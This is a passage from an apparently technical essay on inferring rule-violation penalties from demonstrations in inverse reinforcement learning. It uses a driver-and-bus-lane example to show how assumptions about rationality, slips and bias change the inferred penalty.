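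An expert with violations in 80% of its trajectories may still have obeyed the rule most of the time, because each trajectory in this task lasts 1,000 steps and one forbidden step is enough to make it count as violating. The violations came from random actions, so the experiment tests how the algorithms handle slips, but it doesn't include an expert who breaks the rule when the reward is high enough.

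MECL can use such data because it replaces the factor of 0 or 1 with a learned number between 0 and 1 for each step. It multiplies these numbers along the trajectory, so a violation makes a demonstration less probable but not impossible. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that this is still very strict, because one doubtful step can make the product low for the whole trajectory. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, values each step separately, which lets an agent learn to return to safety after a doubtful step.

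SafeQIL treats every demonstrated step as known to be safe. It raises the value of those steps and tries to keep the value of undemonstrated states below them. If a driver slipped into the bus lane ten times, those ten trips would count as examples of safe driving.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also assume that demonstrations satisfy the constraint and are locally optimal. Their program generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats it as forbidden, on the assumption that the expert would otherwise have chosen it. It also penalises any learned constraint that forbids a demonstrated step. With 90 legal trips and 10 violations, the evidence would be contradictory, because the legal trips would imply that the faster lane is forbidden and the violations would imply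 that it is allowed.

### Adding a slip rate

A simple remedy is to let the driver choose at random on a fixed share of trips, λ, and follow the Boltzmann model on the rest. A random choice between two routes picks the lane half the time, so the probability of a violation becomes

p = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − w))).

The λ/2 term doesn't depend on w, so the violation rate never falls below λ/2, however much the driver dislikes breaking the rule. This suits mistakes such as misreading a sign or following yesterday's route out of habit, where the driver never considers the penalty.

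The slip rate also keeps a single violation from ruling out a hard constraint, so 99 legal trips can outweigh it. If λ = 0.02 and the driver otherwise chooses perfectly, a ban predicts a violation on 1% of trips, and a record of 99 legal trips and one violation has a probability of about 0.004. With no penalty, the model would predict that the driver uses the lane on 99% of trips, and the same record would be almost impossible.

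The drawback is that violations may reveal little about the size of the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the driver otherwise chooses perfectly (β is infinite). Any w above 2 minutes gives a violation rate of exactly 10%, and any w below 2 gives 90%. From 10 violations in 100 trips, the program can infer with near certainty that w is above 2 and that all ten violations were errors. But a penalty of 3 minutes, a penalty of 300 minutes and an outright ban all fit the data equally well.

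The prior then determines the estimate. If all penalties from 0 to 10 minutes are equally likely beforehand, the expected penalty after the 100 trips is 6 minutes. If the range runs to 20 minutes, it is 11. More trips at the same saving wouldn't help, because every penalty above 2 minutes would lead to the same behaviour.

With a finite β, solving the formula for w gives

w = Δ + (1/β) · ln((1 − λ/2 − p) / (p − λ/2)).

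At β = 1, the estimated penalty w from the 10 violations is 4.2 minutes if λ = 0, 4.8 if λ = 0.1, 5.5 if λ = 0.15 and 7.1 if λ = 0.19. At λ = 0.2, slips alone account for all 10 violations and the estimate becomes infinite. The violation rate doesn't determine λ, since each of these pairs of λ and w predicts exactly 10%.

Slips also affect the probability that a single violation was a deliberate trade-off. Earlier, with β = 1, no slips and a uniform prior from 0 to 10 minutes, that probability was 0.67. If λ = 0.2 and the driver otherwise chooses perfectly, it is almost the same, 0.69. But when the prior runs to 100 minutes, the probability stays at 0.67 under the Boltzmann model and falls to 0.16 under the slip model. Under the slip model, a driver with a penalty of 80 minutes is just as likely to violate as one with a penalty of 3, so a prior that includes more large penalties makes it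 more likely that the violation was an error.

Economists who study choices between gambles call such slips trembles. A theory that predicts each choice exactly assigns zero probability to every other choice, just as a ban does to a violation. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, object that tests of these theories usually count the responses that fit and ignore any pattern in those that don't. They propose a maximum-likelihood method that uses all the responses. Such a method has to give the unpredicted responses some probability, and the simplest way is a tremble, the same small chance of a wrong answer on every question.

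Camerer and Harless found that no single theory was best across 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, fitted poorly when the two gambles in a pair had different possible outcomes and better when they had the same ones. Their analysis compares theories about what people value, so it isn't direct evidence that people tremble. Other economists who asked the same question that year assumed a different kind of error.

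### Errors of limited size

An observer may be unwilling to say how probable each error is but still be confident that the driver never makes a very bad one. Suppose no choice ever costs the driver more than δ minutes compared with the better option. Using the lane when w is above Δ loses w − Δ, so a violation implies

w ≤ Δ + δ.

Staying out when w is below Δ loses Δ − w, so a legal trip implies

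w ≥ Δ − δ.

If a driver sometimes takes the lane illegally and sometimes stays out of it when it saves 2 minutes, the driver's penalty must be between 2 − δ and 2 + δ, or 1 to 3 minutes if δ = 1. The interval would be the same after 1 violation in 100 trips or 99, because the bound determines only which penalties are possible, not which are more probable. It also doesn't show whether the violations were errors, since the penalty could be above or below the 2 minutes saved.

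Trips with other savings can show whether the violations that saved 2 minutes were deliberate. If the same driver also uses the lane to save half a minute, w is at most 1.5 and those violations were deliberate. If the driver instead refuses a saving of 3.5 minutes, w is at least 2.5 and they were errors. If the driver refuses a saving of 5 minutes, w must be at least 4, which contradicts the upper limit of 3. The assumed bound is then too small, because it must be at least half the difference between the largest saving refused and the smallest accepted, here 1.5 minutes.

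A driver who occasionally slips, no matter how much is at stake, will eventually break any such bound. That contradiction is useful, but it never appears if every trip offers the same saving. In that case, the program would report a penalty of 1 to 3 minutes for a driver who would give up half an hour to stay out of the lane.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a bound of this kind for hard constraints. Its demonstrations always comply, so only the limit from legal trips applies. If a safe demonstration is optimal, every lower-cost trajectory that meets the known requirements must break an unknown rule. The program samples such trajectories and searches for a set of forbidden cells that every sampled trajectory enters and no demonstration does. On a 25-cell grid, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible sets of forbidden cells, and adding the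 lower-cost trajectories cut this to three.

If the demonstrator may be somewhat wasteful, a trajectory with a slightly lower cost could also be legal. Chou and colleagues therefore assume that a demonstration's cost is at most a fixed percentage above that of the best legal trajectory, and keep only the alternatives whose cost is lower than any legal trajectory's could be. Suppose a driver takes a legal route that lasts 30 minutes, when using the bus lane would take 28. If the driver's route takes at most 5% longer than the best legal route, the best legal route takes at least 28.6 minutes, so the lane must be off limits. If the margin is 10%, the best legal route could take as little as 27.3 minutes, so the lane could be legal.

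A wide margin can leave little to learn, so they also offer a probabilistic version. They applied it to a driving simulator in which people steered around a box and between trees. Any trajectory that cost less than 90% as much as the demonstration counted as certainly unsafe, and the probability fell steadily to zero at 100%. On this scale, the 28-minute bus lane would be unsafe with probability 0.67. The scale is an assumption about how wasteful people are, much like a choice of β.

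Chou and colleagues also prove that when the demonstrator moves in discrete steps, the lower-cost trajectories let the program be certain only about forbidden states within one step of the edge of the forbidden area. The proof concerns where a rule applies and gives no way to measure how much the demonstrator would give up to keep it.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, bound the average loss instead of the loss on each choice. For each demonstrator, the user declares a limit ε on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The program keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Kim and colleagues infer the whole reward and have no separate penalty for breaking rules, but the same bound works for the bus lane. If w is above Δ, the driver loses p(w − Δ) per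 trip on average, and if w is below Δ, the loss is (1 − p)(Δ − w). Keeping both below ε gives

Δ − ε/(1 − p) ≤ w ≤ Δ + ε/p.

When ε bounds the average loss, the range of possible penalties depends on the violation rate. With 10 violations in 100 trips and ε = 0.22 minutes, the penalty w lies between about 1.8 and 4.2 minutes. The Boltzmann model at β = 1 implies the same average loss for this driver. Its estimate is 4.2 minutes, the top of the interval, because it treats the rarer choice as the mistake. The bound also allows w to be 1.8 minutes, in which case the driver made 90 small mistakes by staying out of the lane.

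Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards, provided the declared limits are correct. They also prove that demonstrators can together identify the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal.

Two drivers who share a penalty of 3 minutes show how this can happen. The first can save 2 minutes and uses the lane on 10% of trips, losing 0.1 minutes on average. If ε is also 0.1, the penalty is at most 3. The second can save 5 minutes but stays out of the lane on 20% of trips, losing 0.4 minutes on average. If ε is 0.4, the penalty is at least 3. Together, these bounds imply a penalty of exactly 3 minutes, even though both drivers make mistakes. This result depends on each driver's ε matching their actual average loss. If the first driver's declared limit were 0.5, that driver's trips would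 allow penalties up to 7 minutes.

In a simulated test, Kim and colleagues placed 20 shortcuts on a grid and used demonstrators who each knew about only one. They measured how far the best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy method. The maximum entropy method favours whatever demonstrators do often, so it picked up the tendency of most demonstrators to ignore most shortcuts. It also used a fixed β of 1, so we can't tell from this comparison how well it would do with a better-chosen value.

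In practice, ε may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it while checking how well the result performs. For the driver with 10 violations, reducing ε towards zero would narrow the interval towards 2 minutes, as raising β does in the Boltzmann model. An observer with only this driver's choices has no obvious reason to stop at any particular width.

### A penalty that varies from trip to trip

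So far the driver has had one fixed penalty, but drivers may care more about the rule when a child is in the car or the police are nearby. And because w is measured in minutes, it is lower on days when time matters more, even if the driver's attitude to the rule doesn't change.

Suppose the driver always knows the day's penalty and never makes a mistake. The driver then uses the lane whenever that day's penalty is below Δ. Every violation is a deliberate trade-off, and so is every legal trip. If F(x) is the share of trips on which the penalty is below x, then

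p = F(Δ).

With 10 violations in 100 trips, the 10th percentile of the penalty is 2 minutes. The other percentiles depend on the shape of the distribution. If the penalty follows an exponential distribution, with small penalties most common and a long tail of large ones, its median is 13 minutes and its average is 19 minutes. If it follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with a scale of 1 minute, the median and average are both 4.2 minutes.

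The second result is the Boltzmann estimate for β = 1, because the Boltzmann formula is the same whether the randomness is error or a real change in what the driver values. The driver could have a fixed penalty of 4.2 minutes and have made ten mistakes, or could have a penalty that averages 4.2 minutes but was below 2 on the ten days when the driver used the lane.

A program that plans the driver's routes should act differently under the two readings. If the ten violations were mistakes, the program should avoid the lane whenever using it would save 2 minutes. If the penalty varies, the program should use the lane on about one trip in ten, provided it can tell on which days to do so.

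If the program can't tell, it has to compare the saving with the average penalty, and the violation rate may not show which is larger. Suppose the driver doesn't care about the rule on 10% of trips and has a penalty of 2.1 minutes on the rest. The driver avoids the lane 90% of the time, but the average penalty is only 1.89 minutes. A program that always used the lane would do slightly better on average than one that never did, because it would gain 2 minutes on 10% of trips and lose 0.1 minutes on the others.

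Allowing the penalty to vary freely makes the model hard to refute. When the saving from breaking the rule is always the same, the model can match any violation rate without assuming that drivers make mistakes. A driver who misses the sign on one trip in ten would look the same as one who stops caring about bus lanes on one day in ten.

Slips and varying penalties can occur together. If 10% of choices are random, about 5 of the 100 trips will be slips into the lane. The penalty then has to be below 2 minutes on only about 6% of trips to explain the other violations. Roughly half of the ten violations would be errors and half deliberate.

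The table applies each model to the same record: 10 violations in 100 trips, with a saving of 2 minutes each time.

| Assumption about the driver | Inferred penalty | The 10 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Never breaks a rule that exists | None, because there is no rule | Deliberate; the 90 legal trips are the errors |
| Boltzmann model, β = 1 | 4.2 minutes | Errors |
| Random on 20% of choices, otherwise perfect | Anything above 2 minutes, including a ban | Errors |
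| Random on 10% of choices, otherwise Boltzmann with β = 1 | 4.8 minutes | Errors |
| Never loses more than 1 minute on a trip | 1 to 3 minutes | Could be either |
| Loses at most 0.22 minutes per trip on average | 1.8 to 4.2 minutes | Could be either |
| Never makes a mistake, but the penalty varies | Below 2 minutes on 10% of trips | Deliberate |

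## How a wrong noise assumption changes the inferred penalty

To turn a violation rate into a penalty, a program has to assume a value of β. Suppose the driver really does follow the Boltzmann model, with coefficient β_true and penalty w_true, but the program assumes β_assumed. The driver's log odds of staying legal, ln((1 − p)/p), are β_true(w_true − Δ). Given enough trips, the program learns these odds accurately, but it then divides them by the wrong coefficient and infers

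w = Δ + (β_true/β_assumed) · (w_true − Δ).

Assuming the wrong β makes the inferred penalty too far from the gain or too close to it. The table gives original calculations for two drivers with β_true = 2 when the lane saves 2 minutes.

| β the program assumes | Inferred penalty if w_true = 5 | Inferred penalty if w_true = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
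| 8 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

Overestimating β pulls both inferred penalties towards 2 minutes, and underestimating it pushes them away from 2 minutes. At β = 0.5, the driver whose true penalty is 1 minute has an inferred penalty of −2 minutes, so the driver seems to enjoy breaking the rule. A program that used this estimate would take the lane even when it was a minute slower than the legal route.

The estimate stays on the same side of Δ as the true penalty, so the program still labels the violations correctly. But it can choose wrongly when it applies the estimate to a trip with a different saving. Suppose the driver's true penalty is w = 5 minutes. If the lane would save 4 minutes, a program that inferred 2.75 takes it, leaving her 1 minute worse off by her own valuation. If the lane would save 10 minutes, a program that inferred 14 stays out of it, and she misses a net gain of 5 minutes.

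If the program assumes the wrong β, more trips shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. The driver with w = 5 breaks the rule on about one trip in 400. After 10,000 trips, a program that assumes β = 0.5 estimates w at 14 minutes with a standard error of 0.4, and one that assumes β = 8 estimates it at 2.75 minutes with a standard error of 0.03.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) find the same ratio for a program that infers the whole reward. A demonstrator with β_true behaves exactly like one with β_assumed whose reward is multiplied by β_true/β_assumed. More demonstrations bring the program's estimate closer to this multiplied reward, so "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

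Scaling the whole reward doesn't change its trade-offs. If the ratio is 4, a program with data on trips with different savings will infer a value of 4 units for each minute and 20 for each violation, so a violation is still worth 5 minutes. But a program that takes the nominal reward as given, as MESC-IRL does, can't rescale the minutes, so the whole error goes into the penalty.

Villin and colleagues also bound the performance loss from the mismatch. Their bound grows with (β_true/β_assumed − 1)², so the loss stays small when β_true exceeds the assumed value by 10%, but the bound is four times as large at 20%. The result covers only demonstrators whose multiplied reward stays close to the true one, so it usually wouldn't apply to a reward multiplied by four.

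### Slips and extra options

A program that uses the right β can still infer the wrong penalty if it ignores slips. Take a driver with w = 10 and β = 1 who chooses at random on 10% of trips. When the lane saves 2 minutes, this driver almost never breaks the rule deliberately, but slips produce violations on about 5% of trips. Fitting a pure Boltzmann model with β = 1 to that 5% rate gives a penalty of about 4.9 minutes instead of 10.

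The estimate would be almost the same for a driver with a penalty of 300 minutes. Slips alone keep the violation rate at λ/2 or above, so the estimate can't exceed Δ + (1/β) · ln((2 − λ)/λ), which is 4.9 minutes here. Even rare slips lower the estimate when the true penalty is large. For the driver with w = 10, it is 6.6 minutes if 2% of choices are random and 9.1 minutes if 0.1% are.

Assuming a lower β can correct for ignored slips at one penalty, but not at every penalty. Ignoring slips pulls the estimate towards Δ, as overestimating β does, and lowering β moves it back. For the driver who slips on 10% of choices, β = 0.37 gives the correct penalty of 10 minutes. For another driver who slips just as often but has a penalty of 4 minutes, the same β gives 6.6. The correction fails because the Boltzmann model, at any positive β, makes worse errors less likely, while the chance of a slip doesn't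 depend on how bad the error is.

Perception researchers have long known about this problem. In a typical experiment, a person tries to detect a faint light, and the experimenter fits an S-shaped curve that relates the light's brightness to the share of correct answers. People sometimes blink or press the wrong button, even when the light is obvious. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, used simulations to show that ignoring such lapses can seriously bias both the position and the slope of the curve. They addressed this by estimating the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, while restricting it to small values. In the bus lane example, the curve relates the minutes saved to the violation rate, with w as its position and β as its slope.

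The estimate also depends on how many options the program counts. Suppose the driver sees a single choice, whether to use the lane, but the program counts k equivalent ways to use it, such as k places to merge. The Boltzmann model then multiplies the odds of a violation by k, so the program has to raise its estimate of the penalty by ln(k)/β to explain the same behaviour. With 10 violations in 100 trips and four places to merge, the estimate rises from 4.2 to 5.6 minutes at β = 1, and from 6.4 to 9.2 minutes at β = 0.5.

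Counting extra legal options lowers the estimate in the same way. As in the example of the ten equally quick streets, this can push the estimate below Δ, making errors look like deliberate trade-offs. A wrong β cannot push the estimate below Δ.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) addresses the counting problem by changing the model to account for how similar the trajectories are, so that near copies share their influence on the choice instead of each adding to it. The new model explained people's choices better than the standard model in a user study, and inferred rewards more accurately in small simulated tasks where the true reward was known. It still needs a measure of similarity, though. Two merge points fifty metres apart look like copies on a map, but a driver may see them differently if only one has a camera.

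### Fitting β to a known reward

If someone's reward is already known, their choices reveal β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether finding β this way works better than using the default of 1.

Their tasks used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward for each step depended on the colour. They studied three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and decisions about when to stop a moving robot. In a calibration phase, the program gave the person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that made those responses most probable. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more responses.

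With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model, calibration recovered β with an average error of about 0.05. Ghosal and colleagues judged the inferred reward by its regret, which is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent misses by following that reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and about the same regret as the true β.

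They also ran a small study in which seven people, aged 21 to 58, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, so people made many mistakes. For each reward function, the program fitted β to the data from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

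The fitted β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the person was precise, but comparisons were more informative when the person was noisy. A program that assumes β = 1 for everything may therefore keep asking for demonstrations that reveal little.

Calibration is harder for a penalty. An experimenter can tell a volunteer that red tiles deduct five points, and the volunteer will probably try to avoid them. But telling a driver to act as though using the bus lane added five minutes to the trip doesn't reproduce guilt or the fear of a fine, and people may make different mistakes when they pretend to care. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a person can be made to adopt a given reward function. They chose it for simplicity, and suggest that in practice one could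 fit β to data from people with unknown rewards.

### Whether to guess low

When no good estimate of β is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. In their simulations, overestimating β raised regret considerably, while underestimating it had little effect.

They explain this by noting that a higher assumed β concentrates the program's belief on fewer reward functions, so a single mistake can rule out the true one. Suppose a driver whose true penalty is w = 5 minutes uses the lane once to save 2 minutes. The probability of this choice is 0.18 if β = 0.5, but only about 4 in 100 billion if β = 8. With a uniform prior from 0 to 10 minutes, the average inferred penalty after that one trip is 2.6 minutes at β = 0.5 and 1.0 at β = 8. Both estimates are too low, but the one at β = 0.5 is closer to the true penalty.

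Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is harmless if the person never errs, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β. This is false when the size of the penalty is unknown. If the lane saves 2 minutes, a driver with w = 5 who never errs will never use it. For any positive, finite β, a penalty of 50 fits that record better than the true penalty of 5. The proof is wrong because it maximises only the numerator of the Boltzmann formula, although the sum in the denominator also depends on the reward.

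Their data suggest that assuming too low a β can distort the inferred size of a penalty even when regret barely changes. In an appendix, they also measured the squared error of the inferred reward values. When the assumed β was too low, regret stayed about the same as with the true β, but the squared error was higher. They say this is because adding a constant to every reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that the program averages over all the rewards it considers possible, and with a low β that average can point in the right direction but be too small.

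These experiments also limited how wrong the inferred reward could be, because Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions of the same overall size. The program could not respond to a low β by inflating the reward, as it can when a penalty has no upper limit. If the program's β is too low by a factor c, the bias formula gives an error of c − 1 times the distance between w_true and Δ, which grows without limit as c increases. If β is too high by a factor c, the error is (1 − 1/c) times that distance, so it never exceeds the distance.

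For the driver with w = 5 and β_true = 2, assuming β = 8 makes the inferred penalty 2.25 minutes too low, and assuming β = 0.5 makes it 9 minutes too high. The resulting loss depends on which trips the program later plans. If the lane always saves 2 minutes, the program avoids it under either assumption and nothing is lost. If the savings are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, the driver loses an average of 2.0 minutes per trip with β = 0.5 and 0.13 minutes with β = 8. But if they are spread evenly between 0 and 5 minutes, the driver loses nothing with β = 0.5 and an average of half a minute per trip with β = 8.

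Guessing a low β suits a program that has few observations, or one that will face stakes similar to those in its data. It is a poor choice for a program that must predict what someone would do when much more is at stake. There is also a safety argument for a low β when the driver mostly complies, since the resulting program is too strict rather than too lenient. When the driver mostly violates the rule, a low β makes the penalty look smaller than it is, so the program is too lenient.

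A more recent test also favours assuming a slightly low β. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce QVIRL in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method estimates a probability distribution over rewards and normally needs β as an input. They picked four values of β that produced clearly different behaviour on simulated grids, from random to optimal. They generated demonstrations with each value, trained the method on each set assuming each of the four values, and repeated this for 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations.

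With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed that the expert was less rational than it was. The pattern changed with more demonstrations, but Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating β is generally better than overestimating it. This fits the explanation that assuming a low β protects against reading too much into scarce data.

Their measure was the difference between the probabilities that expert and learner assigned to the best action. This difference can be zero even when the inferred penalty is wrong. For the same driver, a program that assumes β = 0.5 infers a penalty of 14 minutes, and one that assumes β = 8 infers 2.75 minutes. Both predict the true violation rate of 0.25% when the lane saves 2 minutes, because each fitted its penalty to that rate.

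### Which mismatches the Boltzmann model tolerates

The calculations so far use a particular β or slip rate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out in general which departures from an assumed model are harmless. They consider a program with unlimited data that finds a reward under which its model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. The program succeeds if this reward is equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

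The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, even if their choices don't follow an exponential formula. The driver who slips on 10% of choices meets these conditions, and the program that ignored those slips got the right policy for a saving of 2 minutes. It inferred a penalty of 4.9 minutes instead of 10, but both are larger than the saving, so staying out of the lane is still the better choice.

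The condition fails in the ten-streets example, where the driver chose the lane more often than any single street despite preferring the streets. The path model therefore got even the optimal policy wrong.

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard, recovering the right ranking of policies, when β is wrong but not under any other mismatch. The maximum causal entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong value of its randomness parameter. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any mismatch, even under the weaker standard. These results support the general preference for Boltzmann models over perfect rationality, but they don't guarantee that the inferred penalty is the right size.

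A ranking can stay correct under a wrong β because multiplying a whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are better. The program can't do this when the nominal reward is fixed. If every trip offers the same saving, the inferred penalty changes as the bias formula predicts but stays on the correct side of Δ. The ranking of the two routes therefore stays correct, but a penalty of 2.75 satisfies the standard as well as one of 14. If the savings vary, no penalty exactly reproduces the driver's choices under the wrong β. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it assumes that the program can match the observed behaviour. An observer may be able to detect the wrong β from this mismatch.

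The results also cover only one environment. If the environment changes, for example because worse traffic raises the saving from 2 minutes to 4, programs that agreed before can disagree. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policy after such a change, even if the program's model of the demonstrator is correct.

The most restrictive result is that none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policy if the program is wrong about the demonstrator's discount rate, which sets how far ahead they look, or about how they believe actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate find the discount-rate result surprising because researchers often choose that rate more or less arbitrarily. They add that they require the optimal policies to match exactly, and that a nearly correct discount rate presumably gives nearly correct results.

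For example, suppose using the lane saves 2 minutes but always leads to a charge a month later, which the driver would consider as bad as losing 3 minutes if he thought about it. The program has the charge as an input, so w covers only guilt and respect for the rule. The driver never thinks a month ahead and uses the lane on half his trips, so he is indifferent between saving 2 minutes and keeping the rule, and w = 2. A program that assumes he takes the charge into account calculates that he loses a minute each time he uses the lane, and infers w = −1. Neither value of w depends on β, because he uses the lane half the time.

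### Errors that follow a pattern

The driver who ignores next month's charge errs in the same direction every time, whereas the Boltzmann model treats errors as noise around the best choice. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much this mismatch distorts the inferred reward. They simulated demonstrators by changing one part of an ideal planner at a time. Some looked only a few steps ahead, for instance, while others overestimated the chance of good outcomes or weighed losses more heavily than gains.

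One experiment used small random tasks to compare a program that knew the demonstrator's bias with one that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. The score was the log loss, which is lower when the program gives the true reward a higher probability. The Boltzmann program's loss was much higher, and in some cases it was higher than if the program had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

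One example is a grid with a reward nearby and another farther away. A short-sighted demonstrator heads for the nearby reward because the distant one lies beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann program infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Similarly, if a short-sighted driver used a bus lane without considering the later consequences, the program would infer that the driver cared little about the rule.

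Their driving simulation is even closer to a traffic violation. A car had to merge near other traffic, and its planner looked 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. With the two shorter horizons, a planner that gave enough weight to speed overtook the car in front by leaving the road. The planner with the longest horizon merged between the other cars whatever its weights were. If a program inferring those weights assumed the longest horizon, no weights would explain well why the car left the road.

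Part of the damage may come from assuming β = 10 rather than from the Boltzmann form itself. Such a high β makes a program's predictions very confident, and log loss is large when confident predictions are wrong. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to biased demonstrators, results improved. For a demonstrator who was both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the bias.

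But a fitted β did no better than the default when demonstrators were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β for such demonstrators varied a lot with the reward, so a value fitted on one reward didn't carry over well to another. The best β varied much less for short-sighted demonstrators. However, when they were extremely short-sighted, many rewards explained their choices about equally well, so the program couldn't identify the correct reward from how well it fit those choices.

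Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about models that get the bias roughly right. In many of their tests, a program given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than the Boltzmann program. A program that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, confusing a fixed planning horizon with a steep discount on later rewards, also did better than the Boltzmann program.

A program that knows the bias can learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect one. In the driving task, the planner with the longest horizon behaved much the same under all four possible rewards, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward it had. Planners with shorter horizons behaved differently under different rewards. Similarly, a driver who never errs and never uses the lane reveals only that w is above 2, but occasional errors can reveal how far above if the program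 knows how the likelihood of an error depends on how much reward it would lose the driver.

### When a small error in the model becomes a large error in the penalty

The models in these tests were often badly wrong, but even a nearly correct model can give a badly wrong penalty. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small, carefully chosen bias in a person's behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

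Both results have counterparts in the bus lane example. Ignoring a slip rate of 10% changes the predicted violation rate by at most 5 percentage points, whatever the penalty. When the lane saves 2 minutes and β = 1, a program that ignores slips infers a penalty of 2.9 minutes if the true penalty w is 3, which is close enough for most purposes. It infers 4.9 minutes whether w is 10 or 300. The error in the predicted violation rate is about the same in those last two cases, but the error in the inferred penalty grows from about 5 minutes to about 295.

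The difference lies in how strongly the driver's choices depend on the penalty. Raising w from 3 to 4 minutes cuts the Boltzmann violation rate from 27% to 12%, a much larger change than slips cause. Raising it from 10 to 11 lowers the rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Hong and colleagues' main condition rules out ranges where the rate barely changes. Roughly, it requires the log-likelihood of the behaviour to curve so strongly as the reward changes that only rewards near the best-fitting one explain the data almost as well.

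A driver who could save close to w by breaking the rule meets this condition, but one who could only ever save 2 minutes when w is 300 does not. The inferred penalties for the rules people care about most therefore depend most on the assumed noise model, unless the demonstrations include occasions when breaking those rules would have brought a very large gain.

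## What choices alone can reveal

The program can estimate β from the driver's choices instead of assuming a value, but only if it is given part of what the driver values and has data on trips with different savings.

### The scale problem

Suppose the program doesn't know how much the driver values time. Let a be the value of a saved minute and c the cost of a violation, both in arbitrary units of reward. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of a violation are

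ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(aΔ − c).

If a and c double and β halves, the log-odds stay the same for every Δ. The choices therefore determine the products βa and βc, but not β, a or c. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains that in models of consumer choice, too, multiplying every option's value by a constant doesn't change the choice probabilities. Each estimated coefficient therefore measures an influence relative to the spread of the noise.

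The ratio c/a equals w, the cost of a violation in minutes, and doesn't depend on the unknown scale. A known nominal reward of one unit per minute sets a = 1 and removes the scale problem, but the program still has to find both β and w. If every trip saves 2 minutes, it has only one equation for these two unknowns, so 10 violations in 100 trips fit any positive β. Trips that save a different amount of time provide a second equation.

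Virk and colleagues fix the scale by assuming they know the overall size of the reward. They prove that a program can then recover both the reward and the noise level if the options differ in enough ways and the players don't choose uniformly at random. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated noise level is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights stay right. In a simulation, they varied the assumed size from a tenth of the true size to ten times the true size, and the error in the relative weights stayed low.

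### Estimating β and w from two savings

Let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds of a violation when the lane saves Δ₁ and Δ₂ minutes. The Boltzmann model says that L₁ = β(Δ₁ − w) and L₂ = β(Δ₂ − w). Subtracting one from the other removes w, so

β = (L₂ − L₁)/(Δ₂ − Δ₁) and w = Δ₁ − L₁/β.

Suppose the driver uses the lane on 10% of trips when it saves 2 minutes and on 40% when it saves 5. The log-odds are −2.20 and −0.41, a difference of 1.79 over 3 minutes, so β is about 0.6 per minute and w is about 5.7 minutes. With 100 trips at each saving, the standard errors are about 0.13 for β and 0.44 minutes for w. Although β can be estimated from choices in this way, Bajgar and colleagues note that most current Bayesian methods still need the designer to specify it.

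The table gives original calculations for four drivers, each making 100 trips at each time saving. All four use the lane on 10% of trips when it saves 2 minutes.

| Violation rate when the lane saves 5 minutes | β (standard error) | w in minutes | Approximate 95% interval for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.87 (0.13) | 4.5 | 4.1 to 5.0 |
| 40% | 0.60 (0.13) | 5.7 | 5.0 to 7.0 |
| 20% | 0.27 (0.14) | 10 | 6.8 upwards |
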